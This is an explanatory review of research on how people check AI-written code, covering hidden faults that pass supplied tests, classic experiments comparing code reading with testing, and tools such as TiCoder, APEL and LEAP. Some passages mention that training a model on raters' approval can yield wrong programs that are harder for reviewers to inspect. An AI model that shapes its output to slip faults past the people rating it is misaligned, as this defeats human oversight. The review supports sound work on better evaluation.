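Running code can give false reassurance even when the model wasn't trained against raters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent, a model that edits the program itself. Participants had to pass a set of supplied checks before they could hand in their work, and the instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, question the agent, and run the program on their own inputs.

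In a third of the tasks, the researchers had the agent deliver a program with a hidden fault that the checks did not catch. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. One participant, referring to the supplied checks and some test cases, explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

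Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt broke down. The stages resemble the steps a rater needs to catch the fault in the second-largest function:

| Stage | Cases remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All programs with a hidden fault | 71 | |
| Participant checked beyond the supplied checks | 65 | 92% |
| Checking targeted a requirement and produced evidence of the fault | 35 | 54% |
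| Participant recognised the fault | 30 | 86% |

(Participants fixed 26 of these 30 faults. They fixed two more without a targeted check.)

Most of the losses occurred because participants didn't test the requirement that the program broke. In 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In five more, they tested a different requirement. One task involved adding up a member's charges while handling refunds and cancellations, and the faulty program ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge would have produced the right total, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the fault because the balance should have been zero. In another five cases, participants produced evidence of the fault but misread it.

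A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a task with failing checks came immediately before one with a hidden fault, participants resolved the fault in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with a correct program came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. Only six people produced those 11 cases, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive. If it holds up, raters who judge programs one after another could become less careful after seeing a good one.

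The researchers designed the faults in this study so that the supplied checks would miss them, so the 39% success rate doesn't predict how often people miss faults in everyday work. The participants were also completing a task with the agent, rather than being paid to judge its work. As in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, everyone could run the code, so the study can't compare them with people who only read it. Some participants found the fault by running the right test. One noticed that the supplied example didn't include mixed upper and lower case, tested that requirement, and saw the program fail.

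Supplied tests can also mislead if they are wrong, which is a risk when a model writes them. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers correct functions paired with assertions that language models had written. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition does not hold, such as "the returned list is sorted". Participants judged whether each assertion described the function correctly. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, with nearly the same confidence in both cases, about 4 out of 5.

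One faulty assertion was meant to check a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are close together. It skipped all pairs with equal values instead of only skipping the comparison of an item with itself, so it would raise an error on some correct results. An assertion has to hold for every input, which makes it harder to judge than a unit test, so raters may do better with unit tests. But a rater who can't tell that a check is wrong may reject a correct program for failing it, or be falsely reassured when a faulty program passes.

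None of these researchers argues for taking the tools away. Wen and colleagues call for more work on ways to help raters, such as breaking a task into smaller parts, generating tests automatically, supplying written critiques, and having models debate each other. They complain that researchers have seldom tried these aids on errors that mislead people. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software should show users what passing checks establish and which requirements remain untested.

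## The case for careful reading

A rater who reads a program can reach a conclusion about many inputs at once. For example, a rater who notices that sorting keeps repeated numbers can tell that `sorted(xs)[-2]`, the faulty second-largest function, fails whenever the largest number is repeated, as in [5, 5, 3], without first thinking of such a list.

People may not read code that well in practice. Software engineers began to study this in the 1970s by giving programmers faulty programs and comparing how many faults they found by reading and by running tests. In one experiment, professional programmers found more by reading. In others, the two methods did equally well or testing did better.

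### Three ways to look for faults

Most of these experiments compared the same three methods, one of which was code reading by stepwise abstraction. The reader writes down what each of the smallest blocks of code does, then combines these notes into descriptions of larger blocks until one description covers the whole program. The reader then compares that description with the specification (what the program should do). For the second-largest function, the reader might note that `sorted(xs)` gives the same numbers in ascending order, including repeats, and that `[-2]` takes the second from the end. Together, these notes describe a program that returns the second-largest item and counts repeats separately. This doesn't match the specification, which requires distinct numbers.

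In functional testing, the tester works from the specification without looking at the code. They divide the possible inputs into groups whose members the program should treat alike, then pick inputs from each group, especially at the edges. The word "distinct" suggests separate groups for lists with and without repeats. A tester who also makes a group for lists whose largest number repeats will try something like [5, 5, 3].

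In structural testing, the tester looks at the code and chooses inputs that make as much of it run as possible. A common target is 100% statement coverage, which means every statement runs at least once. For a one-line function, the input [3, 1, 2] is enough to reach that target without revealing the fault.

### Professionals who read better than they tested

Basili and Selby's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985) reports an experiment in which 74 people used all three methods, applying each to a different program. The participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland, in two groups, and 32 professionals who developed satellite ground-support software at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The four programs ran from 145 to 365 lines and contained 34 faults in total, many of which the original programmers had made.

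Readers received the specification and the code but could not run anything. Functional testers received the specification and could run the program, but never saw the code. Structural testers saw the code and could run it, but received the specification only after they had finished running their tests.

| Group | Interface faults in the group's programs | Faults found by reading | By functional testing | By structural testing |
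|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 professionals | 13 of 28 | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |
| 29 students | 8 of 22 | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
| 13 students | 7 of 27 | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |

(The faults found are averages per program.)

The professionals found 1.24 more faults per program by reading than they did on average with the two testing methods (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75). Part of that lead arose because structural testing did poorly. Basili and Selby's estimates imply that reading beat functional testing alone by about 0.7 faults (interval roughly 0.1 to 1.3). In the larger student group, reading and functional testing did equally well, and both beat structural testing. In the smaller student group, no method was significantly better than another.

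The professionals spent about the same time on each method, so they also found faults faster by reading, at an average of 3.33 an hour compared with 1.84 for functional testing and 1.82 for structural testing. A few very quick readers raised the reading average, including one who found 14 faults an hour. The students' speed did not differ significantly between methods.

The professionals had mostly used functional testing before the experiment. Afterwards, they said they preferred it because they thought it was the most effective method, although they had found more faults by reading.

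After each session, participants also estimated what share of the program's faults they had found. They guessed 75% on average, but the true figure was about 50%. Readers' estimates followed their actual results closely, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 0.57 for structural testers, who could see the code, and there was none for functional testers, who couldn't. This is some of the most direct evidence that running a program gives people a poor sense of what they have missed, though it applies most clearly to people who can't see the code.

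Basili and Selby recorded every input that the testers tried. On average, the inputs made 68% of a program's faults visible in its output, but the testers noticed only about 70% of those. The inputs covered 97% of the program's statements on average, and coverage had no correlation with the number of faults found.

### Different methods, different faults

Reading and testing caught different kinds of fault. An interface fault occurs when one part of a program is based on a wrong assumption about something outside it. Across all three groups, readers found 46.7% of these, functional testers 30.7% and structural testers 24.8%. A control fault sends the program down the wrong path for some input. Functional testers found 66.7% of these, readers 42.8% and structural testers 48.8%.

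The faults in the programs may explain why. One program managed short lists of numbers, and its routines shared a variable that marked the end of the list. Some routines treated it as the length of the list and others as one more than the length, so the program reported a list with one item as empty. A reader who notes how each routine uses the variable will see the contradiction. Another program arranged text into lines, and a control fault made it print a stray blank before the first word. A tester sees that blank in the output of almost any run, while a reader has to follow the program's first steps closely to predict it.

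If a program had only these two kinds of fault, reading would beat functional testing when more than about 60% of the faults were interface faults. The mix of faults may therefore explain some of the differences between Basili and Selby's groups. The professionals' programs had the largest share of interface faults, and the smaller student group's had the smallest. On average, reading found 0.62 more faults than functional testing in the professional group and 0.77 fewer in the smaller student group, with the third group in between on both measures. This is only weak evidence, because there were just three groups and they also differed in experience.

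### Experiments that came out differently

Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, compared Basili and Selby's results with those of three other experiments. In the earliest, in 1976, William Hetzel paid 39 students and professionals according to how well they did. They found significantly fewer defects by reading than by either of two kinds of testing.

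Myers (1978), in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, gave 59 experienced professionals a small text-formatting program. Some tested it from the specification alone, some had the specification and the code, and the rest reviewed the code in teams of three. The teams found about as many errors as the testers, but according to Lott and Rombach they took the most time. Individuals varied enormously and on average found only a third of the 15 known faults. They mostly tried ordinary inputs instead of unusual ones, and overlooked many errors that their own tests had exposed.

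Kamsties and Lott repeated Basili and Selby's comparison in 1995 with 50 students at the University of Kaiserslautern, using C programs. In the second of two rounds, the students noticed a similar share of the programs' errors with every method, but functional testing was quickest.

Later experiments with students also found no overall advantage for reading. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (Roper, Wood and Miller, 1997), 47 students did about equally well with all three methods, and the ranking depended on the program and its faults. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (2012), Juristo, Vegas and colleagues replicated their experiment eight times at different sites. Both kinds of testing beat reading, which had results that varied significantly from program to program.

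| Experiment | People | Reading compared with testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hetzel, 1976 | 39 students and professionals | Found less |
| Myers, 1978 | 59 professionals | About equal, but slowest |
| Basili and Selby, 1985 | 32 professionals | Found more, and faster |
| Basili and Selby, 1985 | 42 students | Level with functional testing |
| Kamsties and Lott, 1995 | 50 students | About equal, but slower than functional testing |
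| Roper and colleagues, 1997 | 47 students | About equal |
| Juristo and colleagues, 2012 | Students | Found less |

Basili and Selby suggest that Hetzel and Myers got different results from theirs because they used other reading methods. That is plausible for Myers, whose teams followed no set method. It is less convincing for Hetzel, whose readers, like Basili and Selby's, described the smallest blocks of code first, combined the descriptions and compared the result with the specification.

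Experience is a more plausible explanation. Basili and Selby's professionals averaged ten years of programming experience, while Hetzel's participants averaged a little over three, and most of the later participants were students. But in Basili and Selby's study, experience made only a modest difference to how many faults people found, and it didn't clearly help readers more than testers. The choice of programs probably matters at least as much, given what Roper and colleagues and Juristo and colleagues found.

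Researchers also counted success differently. Vallespir, Moreno and colleagues, in *Towards a Framework to Compare Formal Experiments that Evaluate Testing Techniques*, describe two earlier experiments by Juristo and Vegas. In the second, 46 students found fewer faults of every type by reading than by testing. But the experiment counted how many people produced a test able to expose each fault, which credits testers with faults they might not have noticed. Basili and Selby's testers missed three in ten of the faults their tests exposed. Juristo and Vegas's first experiment found one advantage for reading. Readers had less trouble than testers when one fault hid another, for example by stopping the program before it reached the second.

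Together, the experiments show that trained people who read carefully often do as well as people who run tests, but not that reading is generally better. Neither group finds much more than half of the faults.

### Seeing a failure and finding its cause

After their students looked for errors, Kamsties and Lott had them find the code responsible, a step that Basili and Selby had left out. This step depends on the distinction between a failure, which is wrong behaviour that someone can observe, and a fault, which is the mistake in the code that causes it. When the second-largest function returns 5 for [5, 5, 3], the failure is the wrong answer and the fault is that the code never removes repeats.

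Kamsties and Lott's code readers took a long time to find any mismatch with the specification, but then needed very little extra time to locate the fault. Functional testers noticed failures fastest but needed much longer to locate the faults, because they then had to search the code for them. They were still the most efficient overall.

Basili and Selby see an advantage in reading because readers who find a fault also know where it is in the code, which saves a programmer work later. This doesn't help a rater who only has to give a verdict, since one failure is enough to reject the program. Locating the fault matters more when raters have to explain their verdicts or write a critique for the model to learn from. Trying to locate it can also prevent a mistaken rejection, because a rater who was wrong about the correct output will look for a fault and not find one.

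When raters only need to give a verdict, the fairest way to compare reading with testing is by how many failures people notice and how quickly. Kamsties and Lott's students noticed about as many failures by reading as by testing, but reading took longer.

### Two independent readers

The most effective methods Myers studied, in both errors found and cost, had two people test the program separately and then pool their findings. If each person has a one-in-three chance of finding a given fault, and their chances are independent, the pair has a 56% chance of finding it. Real pairs gain less because some faults are hard for everyone to find.

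The gain depends on pooling what raters found instead of counting their votes. Suppose three raters each have a one-in-three chance of spotting the only fault in a program. At least one will spot it 70% of the time, but a majority will do so only 26% of the time. Wang and colleagues keep only the three ratings that agree most, which could discard the rating from the one person who noticed the fault. A rater who finds a fault by running the program can give the others an input to try, and one who finds it by reading can point to the line. The others can then check the claim, so it should count for more than two verdicts from people who noticed nothing.

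### Reading the tests too

Raters who are given tests can read them as well as the program. In *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Spadini, Palomba and colleagues studied whether it helps to read the tests first. They asked 93 developers to review, in a browser, changes to a small open-source Java project to which they had added bugs and maintainability problems. Some developers saw the tests first, some the program first, and some only the program.

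Reading the tests first didn't help people find bugs in the program. Those who did so found 28% of the bugs, against 33% for those who started with the program, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who never saw the tests also found 28%. People who started with the tests did find more of the bugs in the tests, 40% against 17% for those who started with the program, but they found only 8% of the maintenance problems in the program, against 21%.

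People seem to find more in whatever they read first, at least when they are working quickly. Reading the tests first would therefore mainly help a rater catch wrong tests. This could be worthwhile when a language model has written the tests, since Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw. But few reviewers choose this order. Spadini and colleagues surveyed 103 developers, of whom only 5 always started with the tests and 13 almost always did. Many considered the tests less important than the program.

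Automatic testing may make people even less inclined to read tests. In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined review comments in six open-source projects before and after they adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run tests automatically when somebody proposes a change. In Pandas and Spark, the typical share of changed test files that received any comment dropped sharply at adoption, and in Spark it then kept falling. In three other projects, the typical share was at or near zero throughout.

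Across all six projects, the balance of comments between tests and the main code didn't change significantly. Sun and colleagues found a shift towards the main code only when they left out one unusual project, VSCode. Among the 770 comments on tests that they classified, those pointing out defects fell from about 28 before adoption to 14 after, but the overall mix of topics didn't change significantly.

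Silence is also an ambiguous measure, because a reviewer may read a test carefully and have nothing to say about it. The drop in Pandas and Spark is consistent with people trusting tests more once they see them pass, but other changes in those projects could have caused it. If raters react the same way, seeing that a program passed its tests could lead them to read both less carefully.

### From these readers to raters

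The raters Wen and colleagues studied had ten minutes per program. Basili and Selby's participants spent an average of 3.3 hours, and the professionals first attended a four-hour tutorial on the methods. At their average speed, the professionals would find about 0.6 faults in ten minutes by reading and 0.3 by functional testing, in programs with between 7 and 12 faults. The estimate for reading is probably too high, because stepwise abstraction reveals little until the reader has described enough of the program to compare with the specification.

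Spadini and colleagues' reviewers worked under conditions closer to a rater's. Their reviews averaged between five and a half and just over seven minutes, and they found about three in ten of the bugs in the program. This gives a rough idea of how many bugs quick reading finds, although these reviewers were reading changes to an unfamiliar project, and each change contained several bugs.

The number of faults in a program also affects how likely someone is to judge it correctly, and the programs in the older experiments that Lott and Rombach describe all had many. Someone who finds each fault with a probability of one half, independently of the others, would miss all nine faults in the text formatter only once in 512 attempts. That person would almost always reject the program correctly, despite finding only half of its faults on average. But a model's program may have only one fault, and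 the same person would then approve it half the time. The experiments also included no correct programs, so they can't show how often readers or testers would reject one.

The faults came from people, or from researchers imitating people, and nobody had optimised the programs to get past a reviewer. Training a model on raters' approval could make its programs harder to read. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions, which are the kind of small, self-contained block that stepwise abstraction starts with. A reader might still do well on such code by rejecting anything too tangled to describe, but would also reject some correct programs.

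Some differences favour today's readers. Basili and Selby used programs without comments and expected readers to do better with helpful ones. Models often explain their code, though a misleading explanation might be worse than none. Other differences favour running the program. Hetzel's participants waited about 15 minutes for the results of each batch of tests, while a rater with an interpreter usually gets an answer almost at once and so can try many more inputs.

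The biggest difference is that a rater with execution access can both read the code and run it. Basili and Selby kept the methods separate to compare them, so their functional testers ran programs they couldn't read. Hetzel and Myers each included a group that resembles such a rater more closely, with the specification, the code and the means to run it. This group didn't do significantly better in either experiment than testers who worked from the specification alone. Having the code may not help much if people use it only to get ideas for tests.

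Roper and colleagues found that combining the results of the three methods was consistently much more effective than using any one alone. Some of that gain would come from any second attempt, but reading and testing also catch different faults. A rater could write down what the program does before running it, then choose inputs that test anything they were unsure about. For the function that returns the second-largest number, a rater who noted that sorting keeps repeated values would know to try [5, 5, 3].

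## The case for tools that choose the tests and show the values

A rater who can read and run a program still has to think of an input like [5, 5, 3], and the people studied by Dissanayake and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues often did not. Some researchers conclude that software should choose the inputs and show what the program does with them. The rater would then only have to decide whether the result is what the user wanted.

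Three systems automate different parts of checking a program. TiCoder chooses a test for a programmer who is picking between Python functions. APEL builds a tiny database so that people who can't program can pick between database queries. LEAP lets the user choose the input and displays the values inside the program as it runs.

### Splitting the candidates

TiCoder starts with a language model that writes a batch of candidate programs for a request and a batch of tests. The tool runs every test on every candidate, counts how many candidates pass and how many fail, and gives the test a score:

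score = min(pass, fail) / max(pass, fail).

A test that splits the candidates evenly scores 1, and a test that they all pass or all fail scores 0. The user sees the test with the highest score and says whether its expected output is right. The tool discards every candidate that contradicts the answer, then repeats the process with the rest.

A test that splits the remaining candidates evenly is useful because either answer removes half of them. Three such tests reduce eight candidates to one, while a test that separates one candidate from the other seven may remove only that one.

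Fakhoury and colleagues work through a request for a function that returns True if a string consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. The model writes three programs. Program A wrongly accepts a capital first letter and extra runs, program B wrongly accepts extra runs, and program C is correct. The model also writes three tests, all of which expect True:

| Input | A | B | C | Score |
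|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a capital, such as "Hello_world" | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1/2 |
| Three runs, such as "aa_bb_cc" | Pass | Pass | Fail | 1/2 |
| Two lowercase runs, such as "aa_bb" | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |

The model got the expected output wrong in two of its three tests, so the correct program passes the fewest. Ranking the programs by tests passed would put A first. If the user rejects the test with three runs, the tool discards A and B, leaving only C. The test with the capital letter has the same score, but rejecting it removes only A, so the tool would need a second question.

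The score ignores candidates that crash, so the top-ranked test can be a question whose answer removes no candidates. For one function, that test used an empty list. Of 80 distinct candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, for a score of 8/11, or about 0.73. The reference solution also crashes on an empty list, so the right reply is that the input makes no sense for the task, and that reply removes none of the candidates.

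Fakhoury and colleagues estimated the most the questions could help by replacing the user with the reference solution, which always answers correctly. On a set of short Python tasks, a single program from OpenAI's GPT-4 was right 67% of the time. The tool's top-ranked program was right 82% of the time after one question and 84% after five. The model had produced at least one correct program among 100 candidates for only 87% of the tasks, so questions alone could not have raised the figure much further.

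### Fifteen programmers with execution access

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder with 15 people who knew Python. Each person had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks. In every task they had to find the correct program among five, four of which were faulty, or say that none was correct. They could copy the programs into their own editor and run them, so the study compares execution access alone with execution access plus tests that a tool has chosen.

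Each participant worked once without the tool and once with each of its two versions. In one version they judged whether a proposed output was right, and in the other they supplied the output. Both versions used two tests per task and removed the programs that contradicted the participant's answers.

| Before choosing a program | Programs left | Share correct | Average time | Confidence (out of 20) |
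|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 5 | 0.40 | 328 s | 13.5 |
| Judge a proposed output | 3 or 4 | 0.84 | 284 s | 15.9 |
| Supply the output | 3 or 4 | 0.64 | 254 s | 15.9 |

(The number of programs left assumes that the participant answered the questions correctly.)

The improvement from 0.40 to 0.84 was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the improvement to 0.64 and the differences in time and confidence were not. Participants reported significantly less mental strain with either version of the tool.

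The mistakes people made without the tool fit the argument for it. In the underscore task, three people working without it chose three different wrong programs. One had not run any of the programs, and the other two had written tests but could not find one that revealed the fault. In another task, two people first guessed which of the five programs was correct, then tested only some of them.

However, the tool also left people with fewer programs to choose from, which makes a lucky guess more likely. Suppose someone without the tool knows the answer with probability k and otherwise picks one of the five programs at random. A success rate of 0.40 implies that k is 0.25. With the same k, the rate would be about 0.44 with four programs and 0.50 with three, so lucky guesses explain only a small part of the rise to 0.84. But having fewer programs also leaves more time to examine each one, and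 the study's results don't separate that benefit from the benefit of seeing a well-chosen test.

The researchers also chose favourable conditions. They made sure that the correct program was always among the five and that each test caught one or two of the others. In ordinary use, the model might write no correct program or no useful test.

The study collected only about 15 verdicts for each way of working, so the gap between 0.40 and 0.84 amounts to six or seven verdicts. *Intent Formalization*, written in 2026 by one of TiCoder's developers, still relies on this experiment for evidence from real users and calls it small-scale. It also describes the participants as professional developers, although the original paper lists nine of the 15 as from academia.

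### Who should supply the expected output

Choosing a good input doesn't help if the person gets the expected output wrong. One task in the TiCoder study asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it. Of those who had to supply the output, half answered 3, the first gap inside the list. About five people did each task with each version of the tool, so half was only two or three people, but their mistake shows that someone can forget part of a request when working out an answer.

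After one such mistake, TiCoder removes every candidate that returns 0, including all the correct ones. The participant can then succeed only by saying that none of the remaining programs is correct. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting users skip a question when they are unsure.

Judging a proposed output seems easier, but people may agree with whatever the tool proposes. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have agreed if the tool had proposed 3. In the underscore task, everyone who saw the wrong claim that "Hello_world" should return True rejected it, but that fault is easy to see because the request says the letters must be lowercase.

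People can miss subtler errors in a proposed check, as programmers did with the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's study. The worst case involved a function that returns the sorted elements shared by two lists, without repeats. Of the participants shown a correct assertion about it, 92% judged it correct, but only 10% of those shown a faulty one recognised the fault. The faulty assertion kept repeats from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it expected [1, 1] instead of [1].

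A tool like TiCoder would show a specific pair of lists and a specific result, and people may find it easier to reject [1, 1] than to find the same fault in a general formula. Kaufman and Murali did not test this, but they did test whether written explanations helped, and found no overall benefit. Explanations that left out part of what an assertion checked made people more confident than no explanation did, and less accurate than exact explanations did. Programming experience did not predict who would judge the assertions correctly.

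How often people face a wrong proposal depends on the model that writes it. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) reports that expected outputs from two small models matched those of accepted solutions between 28% and 59% of the time, depending on the model and the set of problems. The rates were this low even though the researchers counted only inputs on which all the accepted solutions agreed. Stronger models should do better, but a rater using such a tool would still need to check each proposal against the request.

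A tool could instead take the expected output from the program itself, but a faulty program would pass its own test. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which basing tests on faulty code lowered the share of faults the tests detected from 25% to about 14%. If a tool ran `sorted(xs)[-2]` on [5, 5, 3] and recorded 5 as the expected output, the test would reject a corrected program.

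### Labelling queries without reading them

APEL avoids both problems by showing people the different outputs that the candidates returned and asking which is right. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used it in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* to label queries in SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. The labellers saw a question in English, a small database and up to six possible answers, but not the queries.

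One question asked for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then kept only the names that appeared on both lists. APEL can expose the fault with a database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The faulty query returns "Alice", although neither student has both pets. Someone who knows no SQL can see that this answer is wrong.

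To find such databases, APEL estimates how much an answer would reduce its uncertainty about which query is correct. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each candidate and the sum runs over all of them. Four equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2 bits. If they all return the same result on a database, the person's answer provides no information. If two return one result and two return another, a reliable answer provides 1 bit, and if all four results differ it provides 2 bits. A single question can therefore identify the right query among several, while a yes-or-no question can only divide them into two groups.

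The search first generates many large random databases and keeps the one whose answer is expected to provide the most information. It then deletes 5% of the rows at a time, trying up to 20 random deletions at each step to avoid losing information. After three complete runs, it keeps the best database with no more than 30 rows. The databases people saw averaged about eight rows.

Zhong and colleagues found that small databases could also confuse people. For example, asking for the oldest person makes little sense if the table contains only one. They adjusted the search to favour databases on which each part of a query affects the result, and reused realistic values where possible.

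TiCoder discards every candidate that contradicts an answer, but APEL only lowers the candidate's probability, so one mistaken answer does not rule out the right query. APEL initially assumes that a person knows the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random, which means they would choose correctly between two options 85% of the time. If the right query starts at 25% and the only alternative at 75%, one correct answer raises the right query to about 65% and a second raises it to 91%.

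Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had no computer science degree and had never used SQL. They labelled 240 questions from Spider, a dataset for which database experts had written the original queries. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, generated the candidate queries. On average, 2.5 students looked at each question.

| Difficulty | Codex's first choice | Students using APEL | Original experts | Correct query among the candidates |
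|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The students matched the experts' overall accuracy without reading any code. Their individual answers were right only 72% of the time, and using one randomly chosen student's answers for each question would have given 67% accuracy. Much of the success therefore came from combining answers from several people. For 12% of the questions, no candidate was correct, so the students could not have produced the right label.

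The comparison with the experts is imperfect because they wrote queries from scratch, while the students chose between a model's suggestions. Two of the researchers used APEL to set the standard of correctness, correcting 61 of the 240 original queries. They kept the original whenever a question was ambiguous, and the dataset's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. The standard might still miss faults that APEL's databases didn't reveal. The study also had no group that could write and run its own tests, so it can't show how much the choice of database improved on ordinary execution access.

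Some of the experts' errors were easy to miss in a quick read of the query. For a question about the youngest person, one query returned a single name even when several people shared the lowest age. Another was meant to list every singer with a count of their concerts, but left out singers who had given none.

The students had trouble with vague questions and difficult arithmetic. One question asked how many friends Kyle had, in a database with two students called Kyle. Others required averaging several nine-digit numbers. Counting rows is a crude way to measure how hard a database is for a person, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that a better tool would also account for the calculations needed. Some students found the work boring and would not have wanted to do it again.

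### Showing the values inside a program

Ferdowsi and colleagues tested LEAP, their Python editor, by giving 17 people two tasks, each with five model-written programs to consider. Eight people saw live values. The other nine had a button that ran the code and showed its output, and they could add print statements to see values inside the program. Everyone had execution access, as in the TiCoder study.

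In one task, participants had to find the most common bigram (pair of adjacent letters) in a string and return the alphabetically first one if there was a tie. None of the five programs was fully correct. Several found a most common bigram but handled ties wrongly. The string the researchers supplied contained a tie, but it was hard to see from the string or the final output.

Five of the eight people with live values found the fault by noticing in the display that two bigrams had the same count. The other three found it by reading the code or trying their own tests. Three of the people without live values accepted a faulty program. One of them never ran the code. The other two ran only one program on the supplied string and missed the tie, and one of these two had also trusted an incorrect comment in the code that the program resolved ties alphabetically.

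The other programs gave different results on the same string, so either person could have found a problem by running two of them. A tool that compared the outputs automatically would have flagged the difference. The person would still have had to decide which output was right, but the live display of the counts would have made that easier.

In the second task, which used a library for analysing tables of data, three people without live values ran out of time before they finished judging the programs. One added print statements to each program, had to keep changing and rerunning them, and forgot which programs looked promising. Another ran several programs but saw output from only one, because the others did not print their results.

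In each of the two tasks, three of the nine people without live values failed, compared with none of the eight who had them. If the display made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a fifth of the time (p = .206 for each task). The six failures came from five people. Counting people who failed at least once gives a p-value of about .03, but that combines two kinds of failure and uses a comparison chosen after the results were known. The study is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that live values improve verdicts.

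Ferdowsi and colleagues also found no significant differences in time or confidence. People with live values reported less mental effort and frustration in the data-table task, but not in the bigram task. They also spent less of their time on the panel where they could read the suggested programs. In the data-table task, their median share was 14%, significantly less than the other group's 30%. Reading less may be a disadvantage if the program has a fault that reading would reveal but running it on the current input would not.

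The display could expose the fault in the bigram task only because the researchers had already supplied a string with a tie. A rater using LEAP would still need to choose good inputs or get them from a tool such as TiCoder.

### When the rater sees one program

TiCoder and APEL both find useful inputs by looking for disagreements between candidates. When a rater compares two programs, as with the two versions of the second-largest function, the tool already has two candidates whose outputs it can compare.

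If a rater sees only one program, the tool has to ask a model for alternatives, which don't have to be correct. An alternative with a different fault can still produce a different output, which shows that the input is worth checking. If the rater then decides that the original program's output is wrong, they can reject the program.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, studied how often disagreements reveal errors. When two programs return different outputs for an input with only one right answer, at least one must be wrong. So if a model's program gives a wrong output with probability E on a randomly chosen input, two independently generated programs disagree with probability at most 2E. Frequent disagreement is therefore evidence of frequent error, but programs that agree can still be wrong.

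They tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python tasks. For each task they generated ten programs and ran them on 1,000 inputs. Among tasks on which a model made errors, they found disagreements in 69% for MBPP and 66% for HumanEval, averaged across the models. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, they also varied the number of programs:

| Programs per task | Tasks with errors detected, MBPP | Tasks with errors detected, HumanEval | Model cost for all MBPP tasks |
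|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | 70% | $8.81 |
| 25 | 77% | 83% | $22.03 |
| 50 | 81% | 82% | $43.95 |

This version of MBPP has 426 tasks, so generating ten programs cost about two cents per task and generating 50 cost about ten cents. Using ten times as many inputs helped much less than generating more programs, raising detection on MBPP only from 71% to 74%. This suggests that many of the remaining errors went undetected because the programs shared them, not because the inputs were poor.

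These figures count tasks on which the model sometimes makes an error, so they don't measure how often the method would catch a fault in the program a rater is judging. They also depend on the assumption that each request has one correct answer for every input. In ordinary use, two programs may give different outputs because the request is vague, in which case the tool would have found something to ask the user about, but not necessarily a fault.

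A fault stays hidden if every alternative gives the same wrong output. Suppose a model writes functions that return the second-largest value, and 90% of them ignore repeated values. If a rater is judging one of the faulty functions, the chance that ten independently generated alternatives all have the same fault is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If only half of the model's functions had the fault, the chance would be about 0.1%.

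Models sometimes make a particular mistake more often than they give the right answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a task on which GPT-4o wrote a correct program about 7% of the time, while its most common wrong behaviour appeared 23% of the time. Choosing the most common behaviour would therefore favour a wrong program. A person's answer can overrule the majority, but there may be no correct program to choose, because ten independent attempts would include one only about half the time.

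Using several models might help if they made different mistakes. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with 12 models and 224 problems. If two programs each failed 10 of 100 tests independently, they would be expected to share only one failure. The programs shared far more failures than this kind of calculation predicted. Failures overlapped less between programs from different models than between programs from the same model, but they were still far from independent.

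The researchers also combined programs by majority vote. Using five programs raised the average share of problems solved completely from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain they would expect if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that expected gain. A tool that looks for disagreements needs less variety than a vote, because one program with a different output can be enough to reveal a useful input. Such a tool still can't find a fault that all the programs share.

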